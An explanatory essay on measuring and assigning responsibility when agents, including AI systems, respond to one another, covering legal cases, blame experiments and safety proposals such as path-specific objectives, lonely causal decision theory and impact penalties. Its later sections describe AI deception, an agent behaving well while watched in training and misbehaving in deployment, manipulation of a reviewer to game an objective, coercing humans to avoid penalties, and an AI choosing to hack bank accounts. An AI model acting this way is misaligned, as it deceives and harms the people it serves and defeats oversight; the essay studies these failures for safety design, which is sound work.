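Lally and colleagues use the bounds to find policies that would have done as well as possible in the worst compatible model. They compare these with policies based on the Gumbel-max model, a popular single causal model. Across 100 recorded sepsis runs, the average worst-case value was 1,660 for their policies and −85 for the Gumbel-max policies. Their policies should be expected to do better because the method maximises worst-case value, but the size of the gap shows how much can depend on an arbitrary choice of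 model. The method still needs accurate transition probabilities, which a hospital would have to estimate.

It also doesn't yet cover agent-specific effects over many rounds. Its formulas bound how one counterfactual step could have gone, given the recorded step. Calculating an agent-specific effect requires considering the alternative run and the mixed run together, with the same noise in both, and separate bounds on each run don't account for this shared noise. Separate bounds were enough for the table only because the patient's condition in the mixed run was the recorded one.

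## Whether another agent's response lessens responsibility

An investigator couldn't use these numbers directly to assign blame, even if they were known exactly. An agent-specific effect can show that 40 of the 100 points passed through the reviewer, but it doesn't follow that the reviewer is responsible for 40 points or that the adviser is responsible for only 60.

To hold the reviewer responsible, we also need to know whether they had a real choice, what they knew, and whether they chose badly given that knowledge. Suppose the reviewer overrides C and gives the drug because the hospital's guidelines require it. The guidelines are right for most patients, but this patient is an exception. The reviewer-specific effect is still 40, but few people would blame the reviewer for any of it.

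Concluding that the adviser is less responsible requires a further premise. Perhaps the adviser couldn't have foreseen the reviewer's response. Perhaps the total amount of responsibility is fixed, so whatever the reviewer bears reduces the adviser's share. Or perhaps the reviewer's free choice breaks the link between the adviser and the harm. An adviser may be entitled to one of these excuses without the others.

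### The clinician who couldn't predict the AI

In their later paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues propose combining their measure with foreseeability. They note that methods for assigning blame typically identify the actions critical to the outcome, then assess how far each agent could or should have predicted the consequences of acting differently. In the failed sepsis treatment, the clinician might be expected to predict how following the AI's recommendation would affect the patient directly, but not how the AI would respond, especially if she had never worked with the current version. They suggest that in that case she would receive 73.5% of the blame for her action instead of all of it.

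The paper gives only the result, but it matches what is left of the total effect after subtracting the AI's 26.5%, namely the parts that run through the patient's state and the clinician's own later decisions:

$$54.4\% + 19.1\% = 73.5\%.$$

In terms of the patient's chances, she would answer for about 0.60 of the 0.82 that an override would have added.

It seems fair to excuse people for what they couldn't foresee, but this subtraction doesn't quite do that. The 54.4% is calculated assuming the AI responses that she supposedly couldn't predict, and some of it might disappear if the AI had acted as before. The clinician's 19.1% has a similar problem, because her later decisions depend on a patient whom the AI's recommendations have also affected.

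In the example of the adviser and the reviewer, removing the reviewer's 40 points leaves the adviser with 60% of the blame. But those 60 points also depend on the reviewer's cooperation, so an adviser who expected to be overridden, and the drug to be given whatever they recommended, would have foreseen no benefit from E.

### What the agent expected

A more direct way to allow for foresight is to calculate the effect that the agent expected. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, do this. They compare the action taken, $a$, with an alternative, $a'$, using probabilities from before the act. The difference in the chance of the bad outcome $\varphi$ is

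$$\delta_{a,a',\varphi}=\max\big(0,\;P(\varphi_a)-P(\varphi_{a'})\big),$$

and the degree of blameworthiness relative to $a'$ is

$$\delta_{a,a',\varphi}\cdot\frac{N-\max(c(a')-c(a),0)}{N}.$$

Here $c$ is the expected cost of an action to the agent, and $N$ is a number larger than every cost. A larger $N$ gives cost less weight. The agent's overall degree is the highest value across all alternatives. Cost matters because we don't usually blame Bob for letting Tom die if Bob could have saved him only by giving up his own life.

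Other agents' responses need no separate deduction in this formula, because the probabilities already include whatever the agent expected the others to do. The next table applies the idea to the adviser, using points instead of the chance of a bad outcome and ignoring costs:

| What the adviser expected the reviewer to do | Expected score with C | Expected score with E | Expected loss from recommending C |
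|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the actual rules | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Accept everything; give the drug unless the patient is stable | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| Accept everything; always give the drug | 10 | 90 | 80 |
| Accept everything; never give the drug | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| Override everything; always give the drug | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The subtraction gives 60, which is right only for an adviser with one particular belief. Someone who can't predict a colleague's response still has some expectation about it, and the amount of blame depends on that expectation. To calculate the clinician's share, we would need to know what she thought the AI would do after an override, and work out from that how much she would have expected the override to help. The answer could be well above or below 73.5%.

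Her actual beliefs may also be the wrong ones to use. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who believes a medication is safe because he was too lazy to read a warning about patients with heart conditions. We should judge him by the beliefs he would have had if he had read it. Similarly, a clinician who has never worked with the current version of an AI has a good excuse if she had no way to learn about it, but a poor one if she ignored the training.

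Subtraction also gives an odd result when the other agent's response was helpful. Suppose the example stops after round 1, and an accepted C would leave the patient with a score of 0. The reviewer sees the danger and overrides, which raises the score to 20. E would have given 100. The total effect of recommending E is 80, and the reviewer-specific effect is −20, because reacting as if to E would have meant accepting C. If the adviser couldn't have foreseen this rescue, subtracting the reviewer's share leaves the adviser responsible for 100 points, or 125% of the total. Nobody can bear 125% of the blame for a loss, although the figure does reflect that the adviser risked more harm than occurred.

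An adviser who foresaw the reviewer's response cannot use it as an excuse, even if the response was reasonable. When the response is both predictable and reasonable, the adviser bears all the blame, although the agent-specific effect may be large.

Intention complicates this further. In the version where an accepted C is as good as E, all 100 points pass through the reviewer. An adviser who wants to harm the patient might recommend C in the hope of provoking an override, but put the chance of one at only 10%. The formula then puts the adviser's blameworthiness for the bad outcome at only 0.1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat intention as a separate component of moral responsibility. Roughly, someone intends to affect an outcome if they would have acted differently had their act made no difference to it. This adviser meets that condition, so thinking the plan unlikely to work shouldn't be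 much of an excuse.

### Expecting the worst of everyone else

The bottom row of the table shows another weakness. An adviser who expects the reviewer to ruin every case is blameless for recommending C, however bad C is. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss an extreme version from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. If Jones were certain of this, his degree of blameworthiness for the death would be 0, even though he meant to kill. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this acceptable because nobody can be certain of such a thing, and Jones's blame grows as the probability of Black's success falls. That answer is weaker for the adviser, because the adviser may have watched the reviewer override hundreds of recommendations.

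*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he does too. All of them are right about the others, so each has a blameworthiness close to 0, although together they are clearly to blame.

Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the group's blame. They estimate how much less likely the outcome would have been if the members had coordinated, and reduce that figure according to how difficult coordination would have been. If no two fishermen shared a language, the group is hardly to blame. They then divide the group's blame among its members using the Shapley value.

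On this account, people can be blameworthy for failing to influence others. In one example, a bill needs four votes from a committee of seven, and five members vote no. One of the five believed that each of her colleagues had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that every member who joined in applying social pressure would raise those chances by five percentage points. Given her beliefs, the group's degree of blameworthiness is about 0.390 and her own is about 0.073. If the cost of changing her own vote is lower, her degree rises to 0.120. A member with the same beliefs who voted yes still has a degree of 0.022, presumably because she could have put pressure on the others.

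We can apply this to the reviewer who overrides everything and always gives the drug, if we treat the reviewer's two decisions as one choice and count a score below 50 as the bad outcome. Neither agent can avert that outcome alone, since E never reaches the patient and C can't score more than 40. If they have correct beliefs about each other, each has an individual blameworthiness of 0, but together they could have reached 100. If a free phone call would have let them coordinate, the group's blameworthiness is 1 and each agent's share is 1/2. If coordinating would have cost half of $N$, each share is 1/4. The adviser's low opinion of the reviewer is no longer a complete excuse, because the adviser could have called.

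### Shares that don't have to add up

These shares add up to the group's blame only because Friedenberg and Halpern impose the efficiency condition. They describe it as the whole point of dividing the blame, but they also mention an objection by the philosopher David Cooper. He argues that a group's responsibility sometimes can't be divided among its members, just as we can't say how much of a stew's flavour comes from the carrots, because the flavour depends on how the ingredients combine.

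Adding up shares of responsibility makes most sense for money. If a court awards a victim £100,000, the defendants' payments should come to £100,000. But even here, the law sometimes makes defendants "jointly and severally liable", which means that the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them. Friedenberg and Halpern don't think this shows that each defendant is fully to blame, because the law takes other considerations into account and the defendant who pays can still try to recover part of the money from the others. Their reading is reasonable, but the rule concerns who pays, and blame, unlike damages, has no fixed total. A killer and the person who hired him don't each carry half the guilt of someone who kills alone.

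If responsibility doesn't have a fixed total, as in the earlier voting example, finding the reviewer responsible for 40 points doesn't reduce the adviser's responsibility.

### When someone else's choice breaks the chain

A better argument for reducing the adviser's responsibility is that the reviewer made a free choice. The legal theorists Hart and Honoré, who gave the classic account of this idea, observed that people tend to treat free and deliberate human actions as more important causes than natural events (Carro and Lagnado, 2026, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*). If someone drops a match and the wind spreads the fire, we trace the damage back to the match, but if a second person deliberately pours petrol on the flames, we tend to trace it back only to that person's act. The moral argument is that an informed adult is the author of their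 own decisions, and that tracing those decisions back to whoever created the opportunity treats the adult as part of a mechanism.

English lawyers call such a choice a *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act. The leading modern case is *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). According to the e-lawresources summary, Kennedy filled a syringe with heroin and handed it to Bosque, a fellow resident of a hostel, who injected himself and died. The Court of Appeal twice upheld Kennedy's manslaughter conviction. The second time, as the solicitors' association LCCSA reports in *Practice and Procedure*, it held that a supplier could be guilty if both men were engaged in the single activity of administering the drug. The House of Lords disagreed and allowed his appeal. Asked when a supplier is guilty of manslaughter if the user freely takes the drug and dies, it answered, "in a case where the deceased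 was a fully-informed and responsible adult, never".

But not every voluntary act breaks the chain of causation. In *R v Wallace* (2018), the defendant had thrown acid over her former partner, leaving him paralysed and in unbearable pain that doctors couldn't relieve. Fifteen months later he chose euthanasia, which doctors in Belgium lawfully carried out. The trial judge withdrew the murder charge, reasoning that his decision and the doctors' actions were free acts that broke the chain. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling, holding that a jury could see those acts as a direct response to the injuries, and not as the "free and unfettered volition" that the rule about intervening acts presupposes. The court didn't decide whether the defendant was guilty of murder, only that a jury could consider the charge.

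Agent-specific effects can't distinguish these two cases. In a simple model of *Kennedy*, if the syringe had changed hands but Bosque had behaved as he would have without it, he would have survived, so the entire effect passes through him. In *Wallace*, if the attack had happened but the victim and his doctors had behaved as they would have without it, there would have been no euthanasia, so the entire effect on that death again passes through other people. The courts treated the cases differently because of how free the response was, which the measure doesn't represent.

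In some cases, the law treats the dependence of another agent's response on the original act as a reason to keep the first person responsible. The judges in *Wallace* relied on an earlier case, *Cheshire*, in which a man died from a complication of his treatment two months after being shot. The defence argued that negligent doctors had caused the death. The court upheld the murder conviction and said that negligent treatment excuses the attacker only if it is so independent of the attack, and so powerful a cause of death, that the attacker's contribution becomes insignificant. A large agent-specific effect means that the other agent's behaviour depended on the original act, so by the reasoning in *Cheshire* it supports holding the first person responsible.

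The adviser would have difficulty using the *Kennedy* rule, because the reviewer's job was to respond to recommendations and the reviewer presumably didn't know that the override would harm the patient. The adviser's argument would be stronger if the reviewer did know and overrode C anyway, though an adviser also has a duty to the patient that Kennedy arguably didn't have to another adult drug user. The rule would help the clinician in the sepsis case even less, because the response came from an AI, which isn't a fully informed and responsible adult, so her only excuse is that she couldn't predict the response.

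Criminal courts also don't divide causation into shares. The judges in *Wallace* repeated that a defendant's act doesn't have to be the only or main cause of death, as long as it contributed significantly. They quoted an earlier judgment that leaves apportioning fault to civil law, where courts have to set compensation. A figure like 73.5% would therefore be more useful in a compensation claim than in a criminal trial.

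### How people judge these cases

Experiments on chains of events suggest that ordinary judgements depend on several of these factors at once. According to Carro and Lagnado's summary of earlier findings, people generally see the person closer to the outcome as more of a cause, but this preference almost disappears if the earlier person broke a norm and the later one didn't. People also give more causal weight and more blame to actions that were intentional and whose results were foreseeable.

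Carro and Lagnado themselves asked people about a user and an AI system that stole money by hacking into bank accounts. In one experiment with about 160 participants, each read one of three versions of the story. Participants rated the user and the AI separately on scales from 0 to 100:

| The AI's role | Blame: user | Blame: AI | Foreseeability: user | Foreseeability: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows an instruction to hack the accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 | 81.0 | 51.9 |
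| Is told to make money and chooses hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 | 42.3 | 68.9 |
| Chooses both the goal and the means | 49.4 | 73.2 | 41.3 | 69.3 |

The user's blame falls by 37 points when the AI chooses the means, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of the drop is due to the AI's choice itself. The user's instruction also changes from a criminal one to an innocent one, and the rating for how well the user could have foreseen the outcome falls by about half. Participants weren't dividing up a fixed amount of blame, since the average blame ratings add up to between 123 and 134.

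The type of agent mattered too. When the AI followed instructions, participants saw the user as more of a cause than the AI that carried out the theft, whereas in an earlier study with two humans, people had generally picked the person who carried out the act. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as a tool under the user's control. When they swapped the roles of the human and the AI, participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause, even for the same action. Adding the AI's developer to the story lowered the user's causal rating but not the AI's, so a new party apparently doesn't always lessen every agent's responsibility in people's eyes.

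*Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* (Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, 2024) studies agents who respond to each other over time. Its 50 participants watched 16 animated car journeys on a grid, all of which ended in a late arrival at work. The human knew about road closures and the AI knew about congestion. At some point, the AI asked whether they should switch drivers, and the human decided. Participants then rated each agent's responsibility from 0 to 100.

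The two journeys in each pair showed exactly the same events, but the opposite decision would have got the car to work on time in only one of them. Participants gave the human about 6.5 points more responsibility for that journey, but the 95% interval ran from −0.75 to 13.78, so the true difference could be zero.

Whether the human's decision had been sensible, given what the human knew, made more difference. Bad decisions raised the human's responsibility rating but didn't change the AI's average rating. This is some evidence against the idea that one agent's poor response excuses the other, but it isn't strong, because ratings of the AI varied little between journeys and mostly tracked how long it had been driving.

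Tsirtsis and colleagues also compared several formulas with the ratings. For the human, the best formula combined how likely the opposite decision had been with whether it would have worked. It had a correlation of 0.83 with the average ratings, compared with 0.38 for a formula based only on time at the wheel. For the AI, time at the wheel did better, with a correlation of 0.96 against 0.64 for their own model. Time at the wheel was the best predictor of the human's responsibility for 21 of the 50 participants, and the full model was best for only three, so a measure that matches average judgements may match very few individuals' judgements.

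In *A computational model of responsibility judgments from counterfactual simulations and intention inferences*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg explain judgements of responsibility by both a person's causal role and what their actions reveal about their intentions.

Researchers have compared formal measures of responsibility with people's judgements, but none of these experiments tested agent-specific effects. Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment in which teams played a game that involved counting triangles. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility predicted participants' ratings of the players better than either a simple "but for" test or a measure of how far off each player's count was. Douer and Meyer found in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) that their measure of a human's causal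 contribution correlated strongly with how responsible people felt when an intelligent system helped them decide.

Researchers could use the paired journeys to test agent-specific effects. They could show participants the original adviser–reviewer case and the version in which an accepted C is as good as E. The recorded events and the total effect of 100 are the same in both, but 40 points pass through the reviewer in the original and all 100 do in the second version. If participants blamed the adviser less in the second version, the researchers could tell them that the adviser had known exactly what the reviewer would do, and see whether the difference disappeared.

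## Choosing acts while leaving out effects through others

An investigator judges a recommendation that somebody has already made. An adviser who still has to choose one needs a rule for choosing, and the standard rule counts every consequence. Causal decision theory tells an agent to pick the act with the highest expected utility, where the probabilities reflect what the act would bring about:

$$EU(A)=\sum_i P(A > S_i)\;U(A\,\&\,S_i).$$

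Here $A > S_i$ means that the situation $S_i$ would obtain if the agent did $A$, and $U$ is the value of the result. The formula is the same whether or not $S_i$ would come about through somebody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes causation from responsibility. Oxygen and a flame both cause tinder to burn, but only the flame is responsible for the fire. The entry says that a decision-maker should consider all of an act's effects, including those for which the act isn't responsible in this sense.

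An adviser who knows the reviewer's rules therefore scores E at 100 and C at 0. This seems right, because harm that comes through a colleague is no better for the patient.

The case for having an agent ignore some of its effects when it chooses an act is strongest when we don't fully trust its goal. An AI system that earns a reward for every click can do well by learning what its users like, but also by making their tastes more predictable. Researchers have therefore proposed agents that ignore some of their effects on people, or some of the effects that happen through people. The three proposals below predate agent-specific effects and don't use that formula, but they are related to the idea because each has to specify what other people would do in a course of events that never happens.

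### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by influencing it on purpose. A user's political beliefs are an example. Few people would want to write down which beliefs an AI should encourage, so Farquhar and colleagues try to remove the AI's reason to influence beliefs at all.

They do this with a *path-specific objective*, which scores an act by its effect along paths that avoid the delicate part. The calculation has four steps:

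1. Choose a default action $\bar a$.
2. Work out how the delicate part $Z$ would develop if the agent took the default action.
3. For each action $a$ that the agent is considering, calculate the result with $Z$ set to those default values.
4. Choose the action with the best result.

Apart from a constant, the score of an action is

$$\mathcal U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a},$$

the utility when the agent takes action $a$ now and follows policy $\pi$ later, while $Z$ develops as it would have under $\bar a$. If $Z$ is the only intermediate variable of interest, this is the natural direct effect with the default as the reference action.

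Farquhar and colleagues use the concept of an *instrumental control incentive*, from *Agent Incentives* (2021), to show that this removes the agent's reason to influence $Z$. An agent has such an incentive over a variable when its expected utility would change if only that variable responded as though the agent had acted differently. A causal graph allows this incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the agent's decision through the variable to its utility. Under a path-specific objective, $Z$ still affects the score, but the agent's action no longer affects the value of $Z$ used in the calculation, so there is no such chain and the agent gains nothing by changing $Z$. This works only if the default values don't depend on the action under consideration, even indirectly.

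Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the result with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. Under a path-specific objective that freezes the person's position, pushing has no benefit, so the agent takes the long way.

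If the person ends up in the river anyway, the agent takes the short way, because the calculation now treats the person's new position as fixed. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with an agent that acted at random 10% of the time and so sometimes pushed the person in by accident. They consider the response desirable in many cases, since the agent adapts to events without deliberately using the person as a means. But the agent has no reason to help the person out of the river.

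Removing the incentive doesn't prevent side effects. In a simulated recommendation service with 10 types of user and 10 types of article, users became more interested in whatever they were shown. Path-specific objectives slowed but didn't stop the drift in their preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. In a failure case described by Farquhar and colleagues, the articles that a user finds most interesting also happen to radicalise them. An agent trained to maximise clicks will recommend those articles without aiming to change the user's politics, and its objective does not score the resulting change. The researchers regard stability as hard to prove and point out that several earlier safety proposals depended on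 it without acknowledging this.

*Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The recommender still has a reason to offer content the user wants, but changing the user's mind won't raise its score. This amounts to freezing the delicate part at its starting value. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to work out how $Z$ would develop under a policy that people trust, if a good enough simulation is available. If it isn't, a designer can use a rule for how $Z$ usually changes, or freeze it. In the recommendation simulation, the trusted-policy method did only slightly better than the other two.

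The delicate part can also be another agent's decision. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tests this in two small games. In one, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. Its opponent can't see its type and wants to attack only if it is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. Without any safeguard, a weak signaller defends in order to look strong. When the researchers removed the link from the signaller's act to the opponent's decision during training, bluffing no longer raised the weak signaller's score, and it retreated.

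In the other game, the agent knows a number that its partner has to guess, and can earn points only by influencing the guess. With the link removed, every policy was equally good, so the agent learned nothing. Cutting the link rules out teaching and honest persuasion along with deception. Sahbane and colleagues got better results by testing each new policy for deception and rejecting those that failed, which left the agent free to report the number honestly. Their test checks every possible situation in a one-step game, so it may be impractical for larger problems.

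### Lonely causal decision theory

Farquhar and colleagues let the designer decide what to protect. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Hubinger and Shimi (2021) protect every decision except the one the agent is making now. Under their *lonely causal decision theory*, the agent chooses as if its act did not influence anyone else's decisions or its own later ones.

The agent starts with an ordinary causal model. At the moment of choice, it cuts the last arrow on every path from its own decision to another decision. For the adviser, this means cutting the arrow from the recommendation to the reviewer's first decision and the arrow from the patient's condition to the drug decision. The reviewer's decisions still affect the patient. To predict those decisions without the missing arrows, the adviser averages over its possible recommendations, using fixed prior odds. If the odds of recommending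 C or E are even, it expects the reviewer to accept half the time, whatever it actually recommends.

Hubinger and Shimi want to prevent deception but consider it too hard to define precisely, so they rule out a broader class of behaviour that includes it. In one of their test problems, an agent doesn't know whether it is in training, where an overseer is watching, or in deployment, where nobody is. Misbehaving in training earns 1 point and ends the game, while misbehaving in deployment earns 4. An ordinary causal reasoner may behave well for a while in the hope of reaching deployment. The lonely agent thinks its conduct in training can't influence the overseer, so it is indifferent to how it acts there but prefers to misbehave in deployment. Since it can't tell which situation it is in, it always misbehaves, and the overseer finds out during training.

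Leaving out effects through others makes an agent much less useful. The lonely agent sees no point in asking someone to open a door, because it assumes the person will do the same thing whether it asks or not. If a human rates its answers, it is indifferent between good and bad ones. Hubinger and Shimi accept this limitation and suggest using such agents mainly to imitate or simulate others, which doesn't require influencing anybody. Several later posts that cite their proposal, the latest from April 2026, are also about AI systems that predict or imitate.

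The agent's picture of the world can also become contradictory. One commenter on the post imagined an agent deciding whether to burn somebody's kite. At first, the agent thinks the person is equally likely to move the kite left, move it right or gesture angrily. It must keep those odds when it imagines burning the kite, so it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the person will go on flying a kite that no longer exists. Another commenter suggested that the model would show the person miming. The problem is widespread because most acts change what somebody else can do.

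Hubinger accepted the contradiction because it arises only at the moment of choice and doesn't affect what the agent learns about the world. The first commenter replied that such an agent might delete itself to free disk space, since it assumes its later self will produce the same output regardless. This also seems to me the more serious problem with the kite, because an agent that can't account for its influence on people can't account for the harm it does through that influence.

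The cut doesn't stop the agent from exploiting decisions it can predict, either. If it expects someone to press button A, it can rewire the buttons so that A does what B used to do. This changes the consequences of the person's decision without changing the decision. Shimi answered that the agent would at least have no reason to hide the rewiring, since it doesn't expect anyone to react.

The rule also depends on the agent's model labeling which things are agents. If the model represents a person as a collection of parts, none of which is labeled an agent, the rule won't exclude effects that pass through that person, and deception can again benefit the agent.

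### Charging an agent only for its own side effects

Another approach lets the agent pursue its goal but penalizes it for side effects. A penalty for every change in the world gives the agent a reason to stop other people from changing things too. In *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, Turner (2018) calls this *clinginess* and tries to penalize an agent, M, only for its own effects and not for those of a human, H.

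The simplest rule charges M for everything that wouldn't have happened if M had done nothing. This includes whatever H does in response to M. Turner's next version compares the real course of events with one in which M does nothing but H acts as if M had carried out its plan:

$$\text{effects}(\pi_H,\pi_M)\;-\;\text{effects}(\pi_H\mid\pi_M,\;\text{M does nothing}).$$

Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_M$ are the policies of H and M, and the minus sign removes from the first list any effect that also appears in the second. This is very close to an agent-specific effect. The imagined course of events is a mixed run with H as the effect agent, so M is penalized for the total effect minus the part that passes through H.

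Turner then found a case where this fails. M pushes a vase to the left, and H decides to break it. In the imagined run, the vase stays where it was, and H tries to break it but can't reach it. The broken vase appears only on the real list, so H's decision counts against M. The damage needs both the push and the decision, just as the 60 points in the adviser–reviewer example needed both E and the reviewer's cooperation. Subtracting the effect through H leaves all of this joint part with M.

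For each step in M's plan, Turner's final version compares stopping just after the step with stopping just before it, and penalizes M for any difference that also appears in the final outcome. Because of that last condition, an agent that pushes a vase off a table and then catches it is not penalized for a broken vase, because the vase never breaks.

According to Turner, this version penalizes M for its own effects and not for H's. A commenter objected that it might leave too much unpenalized. If M puts a vase on a conveyor belt that later smashes it, the belt is already carrying the vase when the vase breaks, so the damage may look like part of the background. Turner replied that both simulations should continue to the end, so that M would be penalized for the vase once. But in H's case too, the vase breaks only after M has moved it. The rule therefore has to treat people differently from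 machinery if it is to penalize M for the belt's damage and not for H's.

Turner concluded that there would be a trade-off even if the rule could do that. An agent penalized for everything, including what other people do, has a reason to restrict them. If their actions are exempt, the agent has a reason to get them to do what it would be penalized for doing itself, by threats if necessary. The commenter wasn't sure that the first agent would restrict people, since doing so is itself a large effect and the agent might avoid influencing them instead.

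Turner asked how a rule could distinguish M forcing H to break a vase at gunpoint from H breaking it for some other reason, without relying on judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Agent-specific effects make this problem worse. Suppose the vase is within H's reach and H breaks it only because of the gun. If M had made no threat but H had acted as though threatened, the vase would still have broken, so the whole effect passes through H. A rule that ignored effects through H would therefore excuse the gunman entirely, while still penalising the agent that only moved a vase.

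Turner suspected that a solution might use something like the Shapley value. But averaging over the two orders, as in the division between agents and environment, would still attribute nothing to the gunman, while attributing half of the effect on the vase to the agent that moved it. Turner later stopped trying to list effects on the world and instead proposed penalising changes in the agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals. This avoids having to decide who is responsible for which effects.

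### How the default changes the choice

The adviser–reviewer example shows how much these rules depend on what the agent assumes about other people. Turner's penalty is hard to apply to it, because the adviser has no option of doing nothing. The other rules give these scores, calculated for this illustration:

| Rule | Score for E | Score for C | Advantage of E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full causal reasoning | 100 | 0 | 100 |
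| Path-specific objective, default C (reviewer overrides and gives the drug) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Path-specific objective, default E (reviewer accepts and withholds the drug) | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Lonely rule, even prior odds | 52.5 | 17.5 | 35 |

Under the lonely rule, the reviewer accepts the recommendation with probability 1/2 and, independently, gives the drug with probability 1/2. If the reviewer accepts E, the score is 100 or 90, an average of 95. If the reviewer overrides it, the score is 20 or 0, an average of 10. The overall average for E is 52.5. For C, the average is 25 if accepted and 10 if overridden, so the overall average is 17.5. Hubinger and Shimi don't specify whether to draw the two decisions independently. If the reviewer instead is equally likely to accept and withhold the drug or to override and give it, the averages are 50 for E and 20 for C.

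C never scores higher than E under any rule in the table, but the size of E's advantage matters if recommending E takes extra work. Suppose this work takes 50 points off E's score. The adviser still recommends E under full causal reasoning and under the path-specific objective with E as the default. With C as the default, or under the lonely rule with even odds, the adviser recommends C and the patient ends up with a score of 0.

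The prior odds in the lonely rule work like a mixture of the two defaults. If the adviser thinks it will recommend E with probability $p$, and the reviewer's decisions are independent, the advantage of E is

$$80p-20p^2.$$

This is 0 when the adviser is certain to recommend C, 7.8 at $p=0.1$, and 60 when the adviser is certain to recommend E. An adviser that usually recommends C therefore sees little reason to change, because it expects the reviewer to keep reacting to C. If the prior comes from the agent's past behaviour, past bad choices can lead the agent to keep making them.

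Some philosophers object to giving an agent such odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Isaac Levi's view that people can't assign probabilities to their own acts while they are deciding what to do. James Joyce disagreed, but pointed out that standard causal decision theory doesn't need these probabilities. The lonely rule does need them, at least when other people's decisions help determine what the act achieves.

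The best default also depends on what the designer wants to exclude. The next table shows the advantage of E in the original example and the two altered versions from the first section:

| Version of the example | Full causal reasoning | Default C | Default E | Lonely rule, even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 100 | 0 | 60 | 35 |
| Accepted C is as good as E | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer accepts everything; C makes the patient critical | 100 | 90 | 80 | 85 |

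In the bottom row the choice of default hardly matters, because the reviewer reacts to the recommendation only when deciding about the drug. In the middle row every rule except full causal reasoning rates E and C equally. This would be reasonable for testing the adviser's medical knowledge, since the treatments are equally good, but it is a terrible way to choose a recommendation, because the patient loses 100 points if the adviser recommends C, and the adviser could easily have prevented this.

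If C is the default in the original example, even the medical difference between the treatments is hidden, as it was with the natural direct effect. Farquhar and colleagues recommend a trustworthy default policy, presumably E here. But a designer who already knows that E is the right recommendation has little need for the adviser.

### Would an agent-specific term help?

One way to use agent-specific effects in a choice is to subtract them. With C as the reference action, the adviser would score each act by its total effect minus the part that passes through the reviewer. If $Z_a$ stands for the reviewer's response to act $a$, the score is

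$$Y_{a,Z_a}-Y_{C,Z_a}.$$

For E this gives 100 − 40 = 60, the same advantage as a path-specific objective with E as the default. Unlike that objective, it lets the reviewer's response vary with the act being considered, which gives the adviser a new reason to manipulate the reviewer.

Suppose the adviser can also recommend E and talk the reviewer into giving the drug. The patient is then stable but gets an unnecessary drug, for a score of 90. If the adviser had recommended C and the reviewer had still given the drug, the score would have been 10. The new objective gives this act 90 − 10 = 80 points, more than the 60 for only recommending E. The adviser scores higher by persuading the reviewer to harm the patient, because the drug would have done even more harm after C. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by requiring default values that do not depend on the agent's act.

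Penalising the size of the reviewer-specific effect doesn't work either. Recommending E alone has an effect of 40 through the reviewer, while recommending E and urging the drug has an effect of 10. If the adviser loses $w$ points for each point that passes through the reviewer, the two acts score $100-40w$ and $90-10w$. The adviser will urge the harmful drug whenever $w$ is greater than 1/3, because the penalty gives the adviser a reason to avoid the reviewer's good response to E.

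Some designers instead train agents to have more influence on one another. *MAGIC* (2026), a training method for teams of AI agents, replaces one agent's action with several alternatives and uses a learned model to predict how its teammates' situations would change. A larger predicted difference counts as a larger effect. Because an agent can change what its teammates do without helping the team, an agent-specific effect would add information about whether their responses improved the result.

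A better result doesn't by itself make influence acceptable. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) warns that rewarding persuasion may make an agent more influential without making the beliefs it spreads any truer. The paper recommends separately assessing whether the agent understands the situation, whether its message has the intended effect, and whether that effect serves an appropriate shared goal. Measuring an agent-specific effect could help assess the consequences, but it doesn't distinguish an honest warning from a lie that produces the same response.

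The measure therefore looks more useful for checking an agent than for guiding its choices. Designers could let an adviser reason about all the consequences of its acts, then use a simulation to calculate how much of its success came through the reviewer. If that share was large, they could examine what the adviser had said and test it for deception, as Sahbane and colleagues do. They would have to keep the measure out of the adviser's reward, or the adviser could learn to lower it by recommending the unnecessary drug.
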